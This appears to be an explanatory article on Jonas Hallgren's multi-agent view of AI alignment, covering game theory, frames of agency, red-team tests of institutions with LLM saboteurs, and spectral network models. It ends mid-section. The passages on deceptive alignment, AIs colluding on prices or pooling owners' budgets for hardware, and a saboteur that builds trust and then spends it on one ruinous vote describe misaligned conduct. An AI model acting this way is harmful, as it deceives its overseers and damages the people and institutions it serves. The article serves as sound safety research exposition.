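# Jonas Hallgren's case for treating AI alignment as a multi-agent problem

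## Who Jonas Hallgren is, and why aligned AIs can still produce bad outcomes together

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Most of this work is single-agent alignment, where an agent is anything that acts towards a goal. A developer trains one model, checks whether it does what its developer or user wants, and corrects it where it doesn't. Jonas Hallgren, co-director of the research group Equilibria Network, thinks this covers only part of the problem. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, Hallgren argues for a multi-agent framing, in which safety also depends on how AIs, people and institutions interact, and researchers have to study those interactions as well as individual systems.

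In a reply to a reader of *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment*, an Equilibria Network post, Hallgren calls large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) "semi-aligned" and expects their effects to depend on the coalitions that form among them. Hallgren does not assume that single-agent alignment will succeed completely, or that it will fail.

### Hallgren's background and posts

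Besides working at Equilibria Network, Hallgren is affiliated with Uppsala University in Sweden and wrote a bachelor's thesis that used LLMs to simulate voting systems under attack. Equilibria Network builds simulation software for testing ways of coordinating people and AIs, such as democratic procedures and markets, before anyone deploys them. Hallgren compares individual agents to trees in a forest, with game theory describing how the trees interact. Hallgren's own work looks at the forest as a whole, including the shape of the network, the effects across an entire market or democracy, and how to protect such systems. Hallgren reads across disciplines on the assumption that somebody in another field has already solved the problem. An older profile lists Hallgren as working at a startup on "Collective Intelligence Safety or Applied Cooperative AI".

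On the Effective Altruism Forum, Hallgren describes a set of safety beliefs that mixes "Paul Christiano's, Andrew Critch's and Def/Acc". Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and has also written about people losing control gradually, without any single catastrophe. Critch, a researcher associated with the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued for studying many AIs together. Def/Acc is short for defensive accelerationism, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised in 2023. Its supporters want technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, to advance faster than those that help attackers.

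The writings that bear on the multi-agent framing begin in 2023:

- 9 May 2023: *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms*, on whether agents can coordinate by respecting the lines that separate one agent from another.
- 8 October 2024: *What does the systems perspective say about effective interventions?*, a question to EA Forum readers.
- 15 August 2025: *A Phylogeny of Agents*, on how different sciences see different kinds of agent in one system, with an ant colony and an automated firm as examples.
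- 7 November 2025: *Cancer; A Crime Story (and other tales of optimization gone wrong)*.
- 27 February 2026: *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, a draft paper on how societies lose the ability to find out what is true once AI handles much of their information.

Equilibria Network also published two related posts in 2025 or later. *System Level Safety Evaluations* proposes tests of whether an institution keeps working under attack, and *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment* proposes ways to measure the balance of influence between people and AIs in a network. In 2026 Hallgren also posted a comic story about a character named Gnerk, who uses the mathematics of networks to try to understand swarm attacks.

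Readers have paid these posts modest attention. The one on boundaries had 9 points and 3 comments in Hallgren's LessWrong listing of early 2025, and the question about the systems perspective drew two comments on the EA Forum. *A Phylogeny of Agents* got a real but short discussion on LessWrong. In *Jonas Hallgren's Shortform*, a running page of short notes, Hallgren describes working hard on serious posts that get fewer than 20 upvotes. Hallgren's own site describes the drafts as written with LLM help and "systematically overconfident", which is a reason to treat the 2026 paper as a set of proposals.

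Hallgren explains his motivation more plainly in some of his shorter notes than in his long posts. In one, he borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know what place they will have in it. Hallgren asks the reader to imagine joining a social network full of people and AIs. Some of the AIs serve the reader and some do not, and large corporations run most of them, because more powerful people and companies run more AIs. He then asks how each AI should behave if the reader could turn out to be anyone on the network. An AI that acts purely as its owner's tool may look fine on its own, but much worse if every AI on the network behaves that way.

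Hallgren writes that a billion copies of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, could not have done much coordinated work, so agents apparently need to pass some threshold of ability before they can collaborate. Nobody knows where further thresholds lie. If Hallgren is right, a developer cannot learn what a thousand copies of a model can do together by testing a single copy.

### A game between two obedient AIs

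Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of options. An equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing only its own behaviour, and it need not be good for any of them.

The following example is not Hallgren's. Two firms each own an AI that obeys its owner perfectly. Each AI must either take care, by testing a new product properly, or race to release it. The payoffs are as follows.

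| | Firm B takes care | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Firm A's AI chooses the action with the highest payoff for firm A. If B takes care, A gets 3 from taking care and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from taking care and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so its AI doesn't need to guess what B will do. Firm B's AI faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both race and each owner gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had taken care.

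If both firms take care, either can move from 3 to 4 by racing. If both race, a firm that switches to care on its own drops from 2 to 1, so both racing is the equilibrium. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI has disobeyed, deceived anyone or made a mistake, and a more obedient or more intelligent AI in the same position would still race.

One objection is that a properly aligned AI would care about everyone, not only its owner. This is partly right. An AI that maximises the sum of the two payoffs will take care whatever the other firm does, because the total is then higher (6 rather than 5 if the other firm takes care, 5 rather than 4 if it races). But if the rival's AI still serves only its owner, the rival will race and the careful AI's firm will get 1. That firm then has a good reason to replace its AI. Much therefore depends on whom an AI is supposed to be aligned with, and on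 whether its owner can bear the resulting loss.

Changing the game works better than changing one player. Racing beats care by exactly 1 in each column, so a regulator who fines racing by more than 1 makes care the better choice in both. Repeating the game can do the same without a regulator. Suppose the firms meet every year, and each values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Each AI takes care until the other races, then races forever. Continuing to take care is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while racing now is worth 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Care is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. So two patient firms that can observe each other may avoid racing, but they probably won't if each expects the first release to settle the market.

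Questions like these belong to cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can reach good joint outcomes with each other and with people. For example, its researchers ask how an AI can make a promise that others have reason to believe, or how two AIs with different owners can find a deal both owners would accept.

### Alignment and cooperation as separate quantities

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood generalized the point in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, several principals, who may be people or firms, each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then play against or alongside one another. The principals can lose out through a failure of control, where an agent does not act on its own principal's preferences, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents do badly together.

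The three researchers split each problem again, into alignment and capability. Control depends on whether the AI wants what its principal wants and whether it is competent enough to get it. Cooperation depends on how far the players' preferences agree and how good the players are, as a group, at reaching the best result open to them. These four quantities can vary independently, and the principals' welfare depends on all of them. Neither perfect control nor perfect cooperation alone guarantees a good outcome.

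The two firms above control their AIs perfectly and still end up with 2 each. In the reverse case, the AIs cooperate perfectly but share a private aim, such as acquiring as much computing hardware as possible. They pool the two firms' budgets to buy hardware, and both owners lose money they wanted to spend on something else.

This result shows what can happen, but not how often real markets or institutions have payoffs like those in the table. The frequency matters because different payoffs can change the outcome. If a lone racer got 2.5 instead of 4, each firm would do best to take care when the other did, so both taking care would also be an equilibrium. Two obedient AIs that could talk to each other would then have little trouble settling on it.

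### Where the view comes from

Hallgren did not invent the multi-agent framing. One of its main sources is Critch's 2021 LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues even when the individual agents in it are replaced. The race between the two firms is an example, because a different AI or chief executive would also race if the payoffs stayed the same.

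Critch illustrated the idea with a story about what he called the "production web". Companies adopt AI tools that automate management, the companies that automate most outcompete the rest, and in time they trade mainly with one another. Nobody can easily stop them, and together they use up resources that people need but machines do not. Critch then retold the story with engineering automated before management, and the outcome was much the same. If several different starting points lead to the same outcome, fixing any particular company or AI will probably not prevent it.

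One reader objected that such stories did not prove the need for a new kind of technical alignment research. Critch replied that the post had not claimed this, but that it did support research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AIs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and on social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Christiano also disputed how much of the danger would remain once each AI served its owner well.

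*System Level Safety Evaluations* reuses Critch's term, defining a process as a mechanism that keeps pushing a group towards the same outcome whoever fills the roles. For example, scientific peer review is supposed to filter out bad research whether the reviewers come from famous laboratories or small colleges, and a misinformation campaign spreads falsehoods no matter who passes them on. Critch's processes were mostly things to worry about, but Equilibria Network sorts processes into defensive and adversarial ones and wants to test them against each other, an approach that shows the influence of Def/Acc.

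The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, led by Jan Kulveit, works from a similar starting point. It studies how AIs, people, companies and states affect each other when some of these agents are themselves made up of smaller agents. Kulveit also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that even if no AI seizes power, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work that institutions now need people to do. *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment* builds on that thesis and adds that if a regulator protects human influence in one place, such as financial trading, competitive pressure can move to another, such as the flow of information that traders rely on.

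The field is still small. *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that about ten researchers work full-time on the theory, and lists Kulveit and Lewis Hammond among the researchers. It argues that the work matters because AIs capable of strategy may well first appear in a world that already contains many other AIs, while traditional safety theory concentrates on one idealised agent.

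Hammond is also the lead author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the broadest survey of the subject, which has several dozen contributors. Hammond and colleagues sort the ways a group of AIs can fail by the agents' incentives:

- Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. In the version of the game where a lone racer gets only 2.5, both owners prefer joint care, yet both firms racing is still an equilibrium, and two AIs that cannot communicate might land there.
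- Conflict arises when the agents' goals differ. The original game, with its payoff of 4 for a lone racer, belongs here.
- Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. If the two firms' AIs learned to keep prices high together, both owners would gain and their customers would pay.

Better communication between AIs helps with miscoordination but can make collusion easier, so a developer cannot assume that training models to cooperate more will make the world safer.

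The survey also names seven factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Selection pressure would remove the public-spirited AI from the firm that earned only 1. Emergent agency is the possibility that a group of AIs comes to pursue goals that none of its members has. To look for emergent agency, a researcher first has to decide when a group counts as an agent, and what kind of agent it is.

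## The argument that one system can be several kinds of agent

*A Phylogeny of Agents*, which Hallgren wrote with a co-author who posts as markov, begins with a colony of harvester ants looking for food. No ant is in charge, and each obeys a few simple rules. It follows trails of pheromone (a scent chemical), lays down more when it carries food, and walks around obstacles. If someone moves the food or blocks a path, the ants shift to the new place or find another path. Hallgren and markov reason that most definitions of agency would count the colony as an agent, because its behaviour changes in ways that keep serving the same goal.

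They then ask what kind of agent an ant colony is, and imagine how three observers of the same colony would answer. An economist sees a market, in which a strong trail works like a high price and attracts labour to a good food source. A biologist sees a superorganism, a single living thing whose ants resemble the cells of a body. A cognitive scientist sees an information processor, with memory stored in the trails and attention divided according to where the workers are.

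The post explains the disagreement using the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Somebody playing against a chess computer, for example, does better by assuming it is trying to win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett had one stance in mind, which an observer either adopts or doesn't. Hallgren and markov think each science has developed its own stance, suited to what it needed to predict.

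If that is right, the frames should make testable predictions, and the economist's might turn out to be wrong. In a labour market, a high wage attracts workers, and the wage tends to fall as more of them arrive. A pheromone trail at first becomes more attractive as more ants use it, because each ant that returns with food strengthens it. With two identical dishes of food at equal distances from the nest, the market comparison suggests that the ants will split evenly, while the trail rules suggest that most of them may crowd onto one dish. Hallgren and markov write that economic models predict foraging accurately, but they give no figures. An accurate model would have to account for the way ants reinforce trails.

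### What *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* shows

The post's other main support is *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written by sixteen researchers, fifteen of them at Google DeepMind. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame, meaning the concepts, boundaries and variables used to describe the system. They start from a standard definition that gives an agent four properties, and try to show that an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system has any one of them.

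- Individuality: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the world. In the same way, a programmer can draw the boundary around an AI's whole neural network or around its last few layers only, and the best strategy open to the "agent" may change with the line.
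- Source of action: an agent causes its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In harder cases, whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
- Normativity: an agent has goals. The difficulty is that any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees acts just as if it wanted 20 degrees.
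- Adaptivity: an agent's behaviour responds to what happens to it. A working thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, which one observer may call adapting. Another may object that the thermostat's rule never changes.

The point about goals can be stated exactly in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer the reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. If every action in every situation earns a reward of 0, then every strategy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. No behaviour can rule this reward out. To infer a goal, a researcher has to add some principle from outside the data, such as a preference for simple goals.

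This argument supports the claim that the observer must choose something better than it supports Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice is "arbitrary". An observer could draw a boundary around half an ant and a nearby pebble, but doing so would help predict almost nothing. Abel and colleagues accept that predictive power might be a way to select frames, but leave comparing selection methods to later work. They call their argument purely philosophical and offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

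Hallgren and markov also cite the paper for a claim it doesn't contain, that the frame determines what kind of agent a system is. The paper is about whether a system has agency at all. A biologist and a cognitive scientist could agree on all four choices (the same colony, the same causes, the same goal of finding food, the same idea of adaptation) and still disagree about whether the colony is more like an organism or a mind.

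### The automated AI firm

Hallgren and markov next replace the ants with AIs. They imagine a firm run by many AIs, with no human staff, and judge it through four frames.

| Frame | What the observer looks at | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Whether the firm follows market rules, uses resources efficiently and makes money for shareholders | Aligned |
| Decision theory | Whether it maximises its stated utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is | Aligned |
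| Cooperative AI | Whether it feeds races between firms or harms collective welfare | Misaligned |
| Biological | Whether it has the variety and spare capacity to survive a shock | Fragile, like a field planted with a single crop |

They conclude that the same firm can be aligned and misaligned at once, and that a developer who uses only one frame may solve the wrong problem.

The practical warning is sound, but the example can be explained without the thesis that agency depends on the frame. Each row of the table answers a different question, and all four answers can be true of one firm under one description, just as a car can be both fast and unsafe. The example seems paradoxical largely because it uses "aligned" without saying with whom. The firm is aligned with its shareholders and misaligned with people outside it. The two-firm game in the previous section had the same result within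 a single frame. The biological judgement isn't really about alignment, since a firm could pursue exactly what its owners want and still collapse when a supplier fails.

Frames would matter more where moving the boundary changes which agents an observer finds. In a hypothetical example that is not in the post, ten AIs run a firm. Each has its own task, such as setting prices, buying stock or placing advertisements, and none is instructed to protect total revenue. A regulator bans the firm's best-selling product. Within a week the AIs, reacting to one another, have moved the budget to a nearly identical product and revenue has recovered. An auditor who examines the AIs one at a time finds ten obedient tools, but one who treats the whole firm as a single agent that seeks revenue would have predicted the recovery and would expect another after the next ban.

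Blocking a path to see whether the system finds another is the same test that made the ant colony look like an agent. This case is also an example of emergent agency, one of the risk factors in Hammond's survey. The firm-level frame does better here because it predicts something the other auditor missed, so the case favours Dennett's version of the idea over the claim that frames are arbitrary.

Some researchers would like to avoid choosing a frame by hand. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a related post, aims to find agents in raw data without a prior list of what counts as one. The motive is safety, since overlooking an agent is more dangerous than identifying one that isn't there, and a powerful AI system may not have the distinct physical body that people expect of an agent. One starting point is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off a system's inside from its outside.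 If such a method worked, an auditor could run it on the firm's records and learn whether they contained ten agents or one. Abel and colleagues could still object that somebody chose which records to keep.

### Boundaries and poker

Hallgren had written about drawing such lines two years earlier, in *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* (2023), which contains a way of choosing between frames that *A Phylogeny of Agents* lacks. The post builds on Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch's examples, reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

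In Critch's model, a system has an inside, which he calls the viscera, and a boundary with a passive part that takes things in and an active part that acts on the world. Everything else is the environment. Infiltration is information that enters the inside without passing through the boundary, and exfiltration is information that leaves without passing through it. Critch measures both with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. A boundary fits a system well over some period if predictions that rely on it stay accurate. The auditor of the ten AIs could therefore draw a boundary around each AI and another around the firm, and compare how much information bypasses each one.

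In 2023, by contrast, Hallgren wanted to show that agents will tend to respect each other's boundaries, and that this is more than a local custom. He borrows his first example from Dennett. A seller wants between $500 and $800 for a used computer, and a buyer is willing to pay $400 to $600. They would normally settle on about $550. But if the buyer can tell from the seller's face that $500 would do, the buyer can offer $500 and keep the other $50. People therefore have a reason to keep their decision-making private, and Dennett thinks this privacy is much of what they care about when they care about free will.

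The second example comes from poker, where "angle shooting" means tricking other players into giving away information, for instance by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. Hallgren analyses it with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep the world predictable to them. A trick is a bigger surprise to a player who trusted the other players more. A standard measure of surprise is the logarithm of one over the probability the player gave the event. A trick produces 1 bit of surprise for a player who gave it a 50% chance and about 6.6 bits for one who gave it a 1% chance.

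Honest players then leave for a table where people keep the rules. Hallgren compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and concludes that groups that respect boundaries will outcompete those that don't.

But cheats can change tables too, and they gain the most at honest ones. With the payoffs from the two-firm game, an honest player at an honest table gets 3 each round, while a cheat who finds a new honest table every round gets 4. The argument works if a cheat's reputation follows them or if tables can refuse entry, but Hallgren's post doesn't include either condition. This is a serious gap for AIs, because an AI may be able to return under a new account more easily than a poker player can return unrecognized.

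The poker rule also may not be a boundary in Critch's sense. Critch warns that the word does not cover just any constraint or social norm, and a rule against fake bets looks a lot like a social norm. Hallgren answers that the line between personal and social boundaries isn't clear, and that in a predictable environment an agent's inside can grow to include how other people will behave. One reader asked how something's inside could lie outside its boundary. Hallgren replied that the boundary is a map of the object, and the object can change while the map stays the same. The reader asked for a concrete example, and the discussion ended there.

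### A family tree of frames

*A Phylogeny of Agents* proposes a family tree, like the ones biologists draw for species, of the frames that different sciences use. It suggests that these frames developed to suit different prediction problems, much as Darwin's finches developed different beaks for different foods. Hallgren and markov hope the tree will show which frames share a mathematical ancestor, and so can be combined safely, and which will conflict when applied to the same system. In the best case, alignment researchers could adopt methods from other fields rather than develop their own. The post announced a workshop and research programme at Equilibria Network for autumn 2025.

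The proposal fits Hallgren's wider approach, which he describes as connecting game theory, active inference, computational social science and category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together) without reducing them to one framework. He had raised parts of the proposal before, when he asked Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, about extending theories of agency to collectives and about the biologist Michael Levin's ideas on the subject. Byrnes answered that he had not found that work relevant or useful, but gave no reasons.

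The post does not include a prediction that could show the tree to be wrong, but one can be constructed from six frames, which make fifteen pairs. Historians of science could rate how closely related the frames in each pair are. Modellers who haven't seen the ratings could then use each pair to predict how a simulated AI firm will respond to a shock. If predictions from closely related pairs are no better than those from distant ones, the tree gives no guidance on which frames to combine.

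Closeness on the tree might even be a misleading guide to which models are worth combining. Suppose two models make forecasting errors with the same variance, *v*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of *v*(1 + *r*)/2. If the models descend from the same ancestor and share most of their mistakes, with *r* at 0.9, averaging leaves 95% of the variance. If their mistakes are uncorrelated, averaging removes half of it. Related models may therefore be easier to combine, because their assumptions match, but combining them may improve the forecast less. A useful tree would have to separate how easily models can be combined from how much combining them helps.

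The history may not look much like a tree either. Biologists took game theory from economists in the 1970s and redefined a payoff as a number of offspring instead of the satisfaction of a preference. An AI firm that copied itself across thousands of servers while losing its owners' money would do well by the biological measure and badly by the economic one, although the equations are similar. Fields also keep their methods for reasons besides accuracy, such as mathematics that is easy to teach. Hallgren and markov assume that the surviving frames survived because they predicted well, but they would need historical evidence to show it.

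### What readers said

Hallgren's crosspost to the EA Forum drew no comments. In the longest exchange on LessWrong, a critic began by suggesting that if many descriptions of a thing all fit the observations, they are all wrong, and that researchers should look for terms that would still apply with no observer present. Hallgren answered that the descriptions were incomplete rather than wrong.

The critic then turned to the ant example. Ants don't pay each other, so the critic asked in what sense a colony has prices, and what anyone gains by calling the presence of workers at a spot "attention". The ants behave the same way whatever the people watching them imagine. By then the critic had moved to the more careful position that frames are neither true nor false, only fruitful or unfruitful as sources of questions. The critic compared them to the clusters a person seems to see in a regular grid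 of identical black dots, though the image contains none. On this view, Hallgren and markov are proposing a family tree of ways of thinking about agency, and a researcher's preference among them makes no difference to what an AI will do.

Hallgren accepted part of this. He said he had never claimed to reveal the true nature of ant colonies, and that the project would not be worth doing if combining the frames produced no new way of seeing a system. But he thought the dots were a bad comparison, because seeing one cluster or another predicts nothing, whereas economists talk about price signals because their mathematics works for decentralised coordination. Calling such frames useless seemed to him like betting against whole scientific disciplines.

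Hallgren has the better test but hasn't yet applied it. The success of economics with human markets is weak evidence that it would work for ants or for firms made of AIs, and the example of the two dishes of food shows how a frame could fail outside the field it came from. The critic is right that relabelling a finished system doesn't change it. But while an AI is still in development, its developers' frame affects which tests they run and what they correct, and therefore the AI they end up with.

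The critic also thought that people treat LLMs as minds mainly because LLMs talk. Midjourney, an AI that makes pictures, doesn't talk, and nobody asks what it was thinking when it made one. This is a fair warning about the intentional stance in general, since people may adopt it because a system sounds human, whether or not it helps them predict anything.

Other readers were friendlier. One suggested a battery of tests to audit an AI system across many frames in a comparable way, and proposed adding concepts that cut across fields, such as cooperation, learning and self-preservation. Hallgren agreed, and said the project had started as a taxonomy of agents, but this felt arbitrary, so he and markov turned to the evolutionary approach. A later comment in the same exchange called the idea a "theory-of-theories" that could help people choose among competing approaches to alignment. The battery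 of tests is the most practical suggestion in the thread, because researchers could develop it without the family tree.

Marcio Díaz distrusted the notion of agency and wrote that anyone who introduces it is already in dangerous territory. *How a Non-Dual Language Could Redefine AI Safety* argues that AI systems built on a split between agent and environment will tend to treat everything outside themselves as material to use. A reader objected that the danger may instead come from an AI that draws no line between itself and the world, since it might not distinguish the resources people want it to use from the ones they don't. Díaz replied that such an AI could still tell the parts of the whole apart, and has since described the idea as an intuition that still needs formal work. Díaz wants to change how an AI represents itself, whereas Hallgren and markov are writing about how observers describe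 it.

### The cancer story

*Cancer; A Crime Story (and other tales of optimization gone wrong)* makes a related point through fiction. Hallgren supplied the structure, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the story in the style of a crime novel. In the first half, two immune-system detectives patrol a lung and question a cell called Slick Mike. Mike's surface markers are all correct, but he is dividing faster than he did a week ago and has switched to a quick, wasteful way of producing energy. He has been passing inspections while working for himself, and has recruited three neighbouring cells. The detectives report "deceptive alignment", alignment researchers' term for an AI that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

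The second half moves to Wells Fargo, a US bank whose staff really did open many accounts that customers had not asked for. In the story, the bank wants each household to hold eight products, adds any missed sales to the next day's target, and dismisses people who fall short. A branch manager lets one desperate teller fake a few accounts. Her sales figures rise, her colleagues have to match them, and soon the whole branch is faking accounts. Head office then invites the manager to teach other branches how he did it.

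The story is an illustration and can't serve as evidence about the real bank. Its inspector works for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, and in scenes set in 2013 she cites an estimate of fake accounts that covers the period up to 2016. The only comment on it on the EA Forum is an automatic summary, which calls it "exploratory" and "analogy-driven".

The two cases call for different remedies, although the narration presents them as the same dynamics at different scales. Mike is a defective part in a body that mostly works, and the lung would have recovered if the detectives had removed him early enough. Removing people doesn't help the bank. One branch replaces its entire staff three times in eighteen months, and the targets push each new group towards the same fraud. This makes the bank a robust agent-agnostic process in Critch's sense, and the remedy is to change the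 targets. An inspector who examined the tellers one by one, as the detectives examined Mike, would find many guilty people but miss the targets that cause the fraud.

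## Simulations and mathematical models of groups

When a bank's sales targets cause fraud, a useful test has to stress the targets themselves. Equilibria Network proposes tests of this kind in *System Level Safety Evaluations*, a post signed as group research. The post takes the terms "red team" for attackers and "blue team" for defenders from security exercises, and describes three ways to set up the contest between them.

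- Agent against agent: individual AIs compete directly, as when trading bots try to outdo each other in a financial market.
- Agent against process: individuals try to get past an institution. For example, promoters of homeopathy try to have it accepted as science, and the standard of proof stops them whoever applies it.
- Process against process: two mechanisms compete, such as a misinformation campaign and scientific peer review.

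Equilibria Network most wants to run processes against each other, because it attributes risks such as gradual disempowerment to weak public defences. Its researchers admit that this set-up is hard even to imagine. They also outline three tests that researchers could attempt sooner.

| Test | What the attackers do | What the defenders do | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information defence | Invent plausible claims and evidence for them | Check facts and sources | Share of false claims that most agents accept |
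| Research integrity | Fabricate citations, cite each other in circles and coordinate their reviews | Verify citations and look for suspicious patterns | Share of false conclusions that become consensus |
| Trust networks | Fake credentials and vouch for one another | Build reputations by telling the truth | How accurately reputation tracks honesty |

### The democracy experiment

The experiment in the post tests how well democratic decision-making holds up against saboteurs. Ten LLM agents invest shared resources over 30 rounds, and the group survives only if it invests well. Under direct democracy, every agent votes on each investment. Under representative democracy, the agents elect others to decide. Under liquid democracy, an agent can hand its vote to another agent that has performed well, and can take it back. Prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes so that prices reflect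 their combined estimate, give the agents noisy hints about which investment will pay off.

The researchers told some agents to maximise the group's resources and others, the saboteurs, to reduce them while appearing reasonable. They varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90%. The saboteurs became more cooperative over the rounds, and the institutions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. Equilibria Network gives no exact threshold and doesn't say which of the three kinds of democracy did best.

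A simple calculation, which isn't in the post, shows how much damage determined saboteurs could be expected to do. Suppose ten agents vote between a good and a bad investment, each honest agent independently picks the good one 70% of the time, and a coin flip settles ties. Ten honest agents choose the good investment 90% of the time. If three of the ten always vote for the bad one, the group chooses well only 49% of the time. If those three drift until they vote for the bad investment half the time, the group chooses well 82% of the time.

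The difficulty of the choice also matters. When honest agents are right 95% of the time, three determined saboteurs in a group of ten only lower the group's accuracy to about 98%. A group may therefore withstand a large minority of saboteurs because its institution is strong, its attackers are timid or the problem is easy. Six saboteurs out of ten can win every direct vote by voting together, so if a direct democracy still does well against six, they aren't consistently voting together for the wrong option.

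This is awkward because Equilibria Network wants the same experiments to measure both how well AIs attack and how well institutions resist, and one result can't settle both. A researcher could first give one saboteur sole control of the money. If it fails to ruin the group that way, the researcher can learn little about voting from how it behaves under a voting system. The researcher could also replace the LLM saboteurs with a short program that always votes for the worst option, which would be a crude attacker but would never drift.

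Liquid democracy needs a different check because votes flow to agents with good records. A patient saboteur would invest well for twenty rounds, collect votes and then use them all on one ruinous choice. Until then, it would look exactly like a saboteur that had drifted into cooperation.

Even with better attackers, ten prompted models differ from a real democracy, which has courts, parties and newspapers, and whose citizens can organise against a bad decision once they learn about it. If all ten agents run on the same model, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes carry less information than those of ten people. Equilibria Network presented the work as a demonstration of how such a test could be built, and promised the full protocols in a later paper. Hallgren's bachelor's thesis, *Red Teaming Democracy*, is on the same subject.

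*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), a comparable simulation by other researchers, gives each agent a detailed persona with traumas, triggers and an agenda. The agents debate and pass laws under different electoral systems and charters while the researchers add budget crises, scarcity and betrayals. An agent with its own reasons for wanting power might stick to its goal longer than one merely told to do harm, so detailed personas are worth trying as a way to reduce the drift that Equilibria Network encountered.

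Stronger saboteurs also create a risk, because an attacker could use AIs trained to form coalitions and deceive institutions. Equilibria Network wants to keep such systems inside controlled environments, with help from cybersecurity experts. Cost is another obstacle, because some social processes may appear only among hundreds of agents over long periods, and cheaper models might not reproduce them.

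### Stable goals and stable processes

Hallgren's interest in testing institutions comes from picturing a landscape in which people and AIs tend to move downhill and institutions set the slopes. Good institutions make the slopes lead towards cooperation, and keep doing so after a shock. He thinks totalitarian systems lead step by step towards worse states, while democracy and open debate help a society notice where it is heading and change course. At certain moments the landscape is unusually easy to reshape, and a small push can have lasting effects.

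In the two-firm game from the first section, firms that meet every year can settle into taking care or into racing, which are two valleys in the same landscape. Under the rule described there, a single violation, even an accidental release, makes both firms race forever.

If each AI instead races for only two years after a violation and then returns to taking care, a firm that breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next two years. Care is then stable if *d* + *d*² is at least 1, where *d* is again the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff. This requires *d* to be at least about 0.62, compared with one half under the harsher rule. The forgiving rule recovers from accidents but deters only more patient firms. Designers of institutions have to choose between the two rules, and they can't do so from the slope of the landscape alone.

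In a 2025 LessWrong comment, Hallgren applied similar thinking to AI values. Alignment researchers often want an AI's goals to stay fixed, and he asked for an argument that stable goals matter more than stable processes. One of his examples of a process was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Hallgren thinks that people who endorse such a process after reflection should accept the changes it makes to their values. He also suggested that a well-defined process can apply to itself and remain stable.

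A constitution that sets out how to amend itself is a familiar example, but a majority could use the amendment procedure to abolish elections. Some constitutions therefore make certain rules unamendable, and these rules work much like fixed goals. The bank's sales targets are also a warning, because they formed a very stable process. Hallgren's question is a good challenge to anyone who wants to freeze an AI's present goals, but a process also needs protection from people who would take it over, and somebody has to decide what that protection should preserve.

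### Eight traders and a spectral gap

Hallgren also studies groups with equations, which take less computing power than simulations. In 2026 he began a series that uses what he calls "napkin math" for basic models of collective epistemics, the study of how groups form beliefs. The comic story about Gnerk introduces spectral graph theory, which describes a network using numbers called eigenvalues. *Spectral Signatures of Gradual Disempowerment* works through this method in detail.

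Its main example is a market with four human and four AI traders. Each trader has an estimate of the right price and keeps moving it towards the estimates of the traders they watch. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between traders *i* and *j*, then trader *i*'s estimate *x*ᵢ changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = the sum over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ).

For the whole market this becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*Lx*. The matrix *L*, called the graph Laplacian, is *D* − *W*, where *W* lists the strengths of all the links and *D* lists each trader's total. Each eigenvalue of *L* is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement fades. The smallest is always 0 and corresponds to full agreement, where there is no disagreement to fade. The second smallest, λ₂, is called the spectral gap. It is the rate for the disagreement that fades most slowly, and its eigenvector (the Fiedler vector) shows who is on each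 side.

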